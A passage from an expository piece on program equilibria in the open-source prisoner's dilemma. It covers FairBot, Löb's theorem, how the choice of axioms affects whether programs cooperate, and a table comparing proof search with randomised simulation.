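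Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results of their matches by proving what the programs would do instead of running them. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs in about two months. This makes proof search by capable reasoners look more practical than listing strings, although the programs were small and designed for the purpose.

Even specialists can misjudge such programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and otherwise cooperates. They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true when its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement and make the program defect. Löb's theorem implies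 that such a proof exists.

The results also depend on which axioms each program uses. Two FairBots that use different formal systems can still cooperate if the systems share a core strong enough for Löb's argument. Barasz and colleagues point out that this works even if one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. But the second FairBot is no longer safe. If its opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, the opponent will always defect, yet this FairBot would "prove" that the opponent cooperates, and so would cooperate itself.

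A theory that is too weak causes the opposite problem. Barasz and colleagues describe fair opponents whose cooperation can be proved only in theories much stronger than PA. FairBot finds no proof that such an opponent will cooperate, so it defects. The choice of axioms therefore affects the players' results, since a program can fail to cooperate with a willing partner if its theory is too weak, or lose to a defector if its theory is false.

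### Proof and simulation against the same opponents

The table compares the methods on two pairs of programs. In the random version, each program has a 5% chance of stopping and making its default move. In the second pair, A defaults to defecting and B defaults to cooperating, as in the proof version.

| Method | Each copies the other | A copies B, and B reverses A |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate to the end | Neither finishes | Neither finishes |
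| Simulate, stopping at random | Both cooperate if that is their default | A cooperates 49.9% of the time, B 52.6% |
| Search all PA proofs | Both cooperate if defecting is their default | A defects, B cooperates |

In the second pair, A matches B's move about half the time with random stopping and never with proofs, so random simulation is the better method for A in matching pennies.

In the prisoner's dilemma, proving what an opponent will do gives a certainty that sampling from a simulation can't. FairBot never cooperates with a program that always defects, while a simulator with a 5% chance of stopping cooperates with it 5% of the time. If its proof search has a length limit, FairBot also finishes against an opponent that runs forever, while the simulator usually doesn't.

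Simulation has an advantage over proof when the opponent's code is hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. A simulator only has to run the network, but FairBot defects if it finds no proof, even if the network was going to cooperate. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it rewards players for submitting programs that others can understand. That is a good reason to use FairBot when opponents can choose how to write their code, but not when an opponent's program has no readable version.
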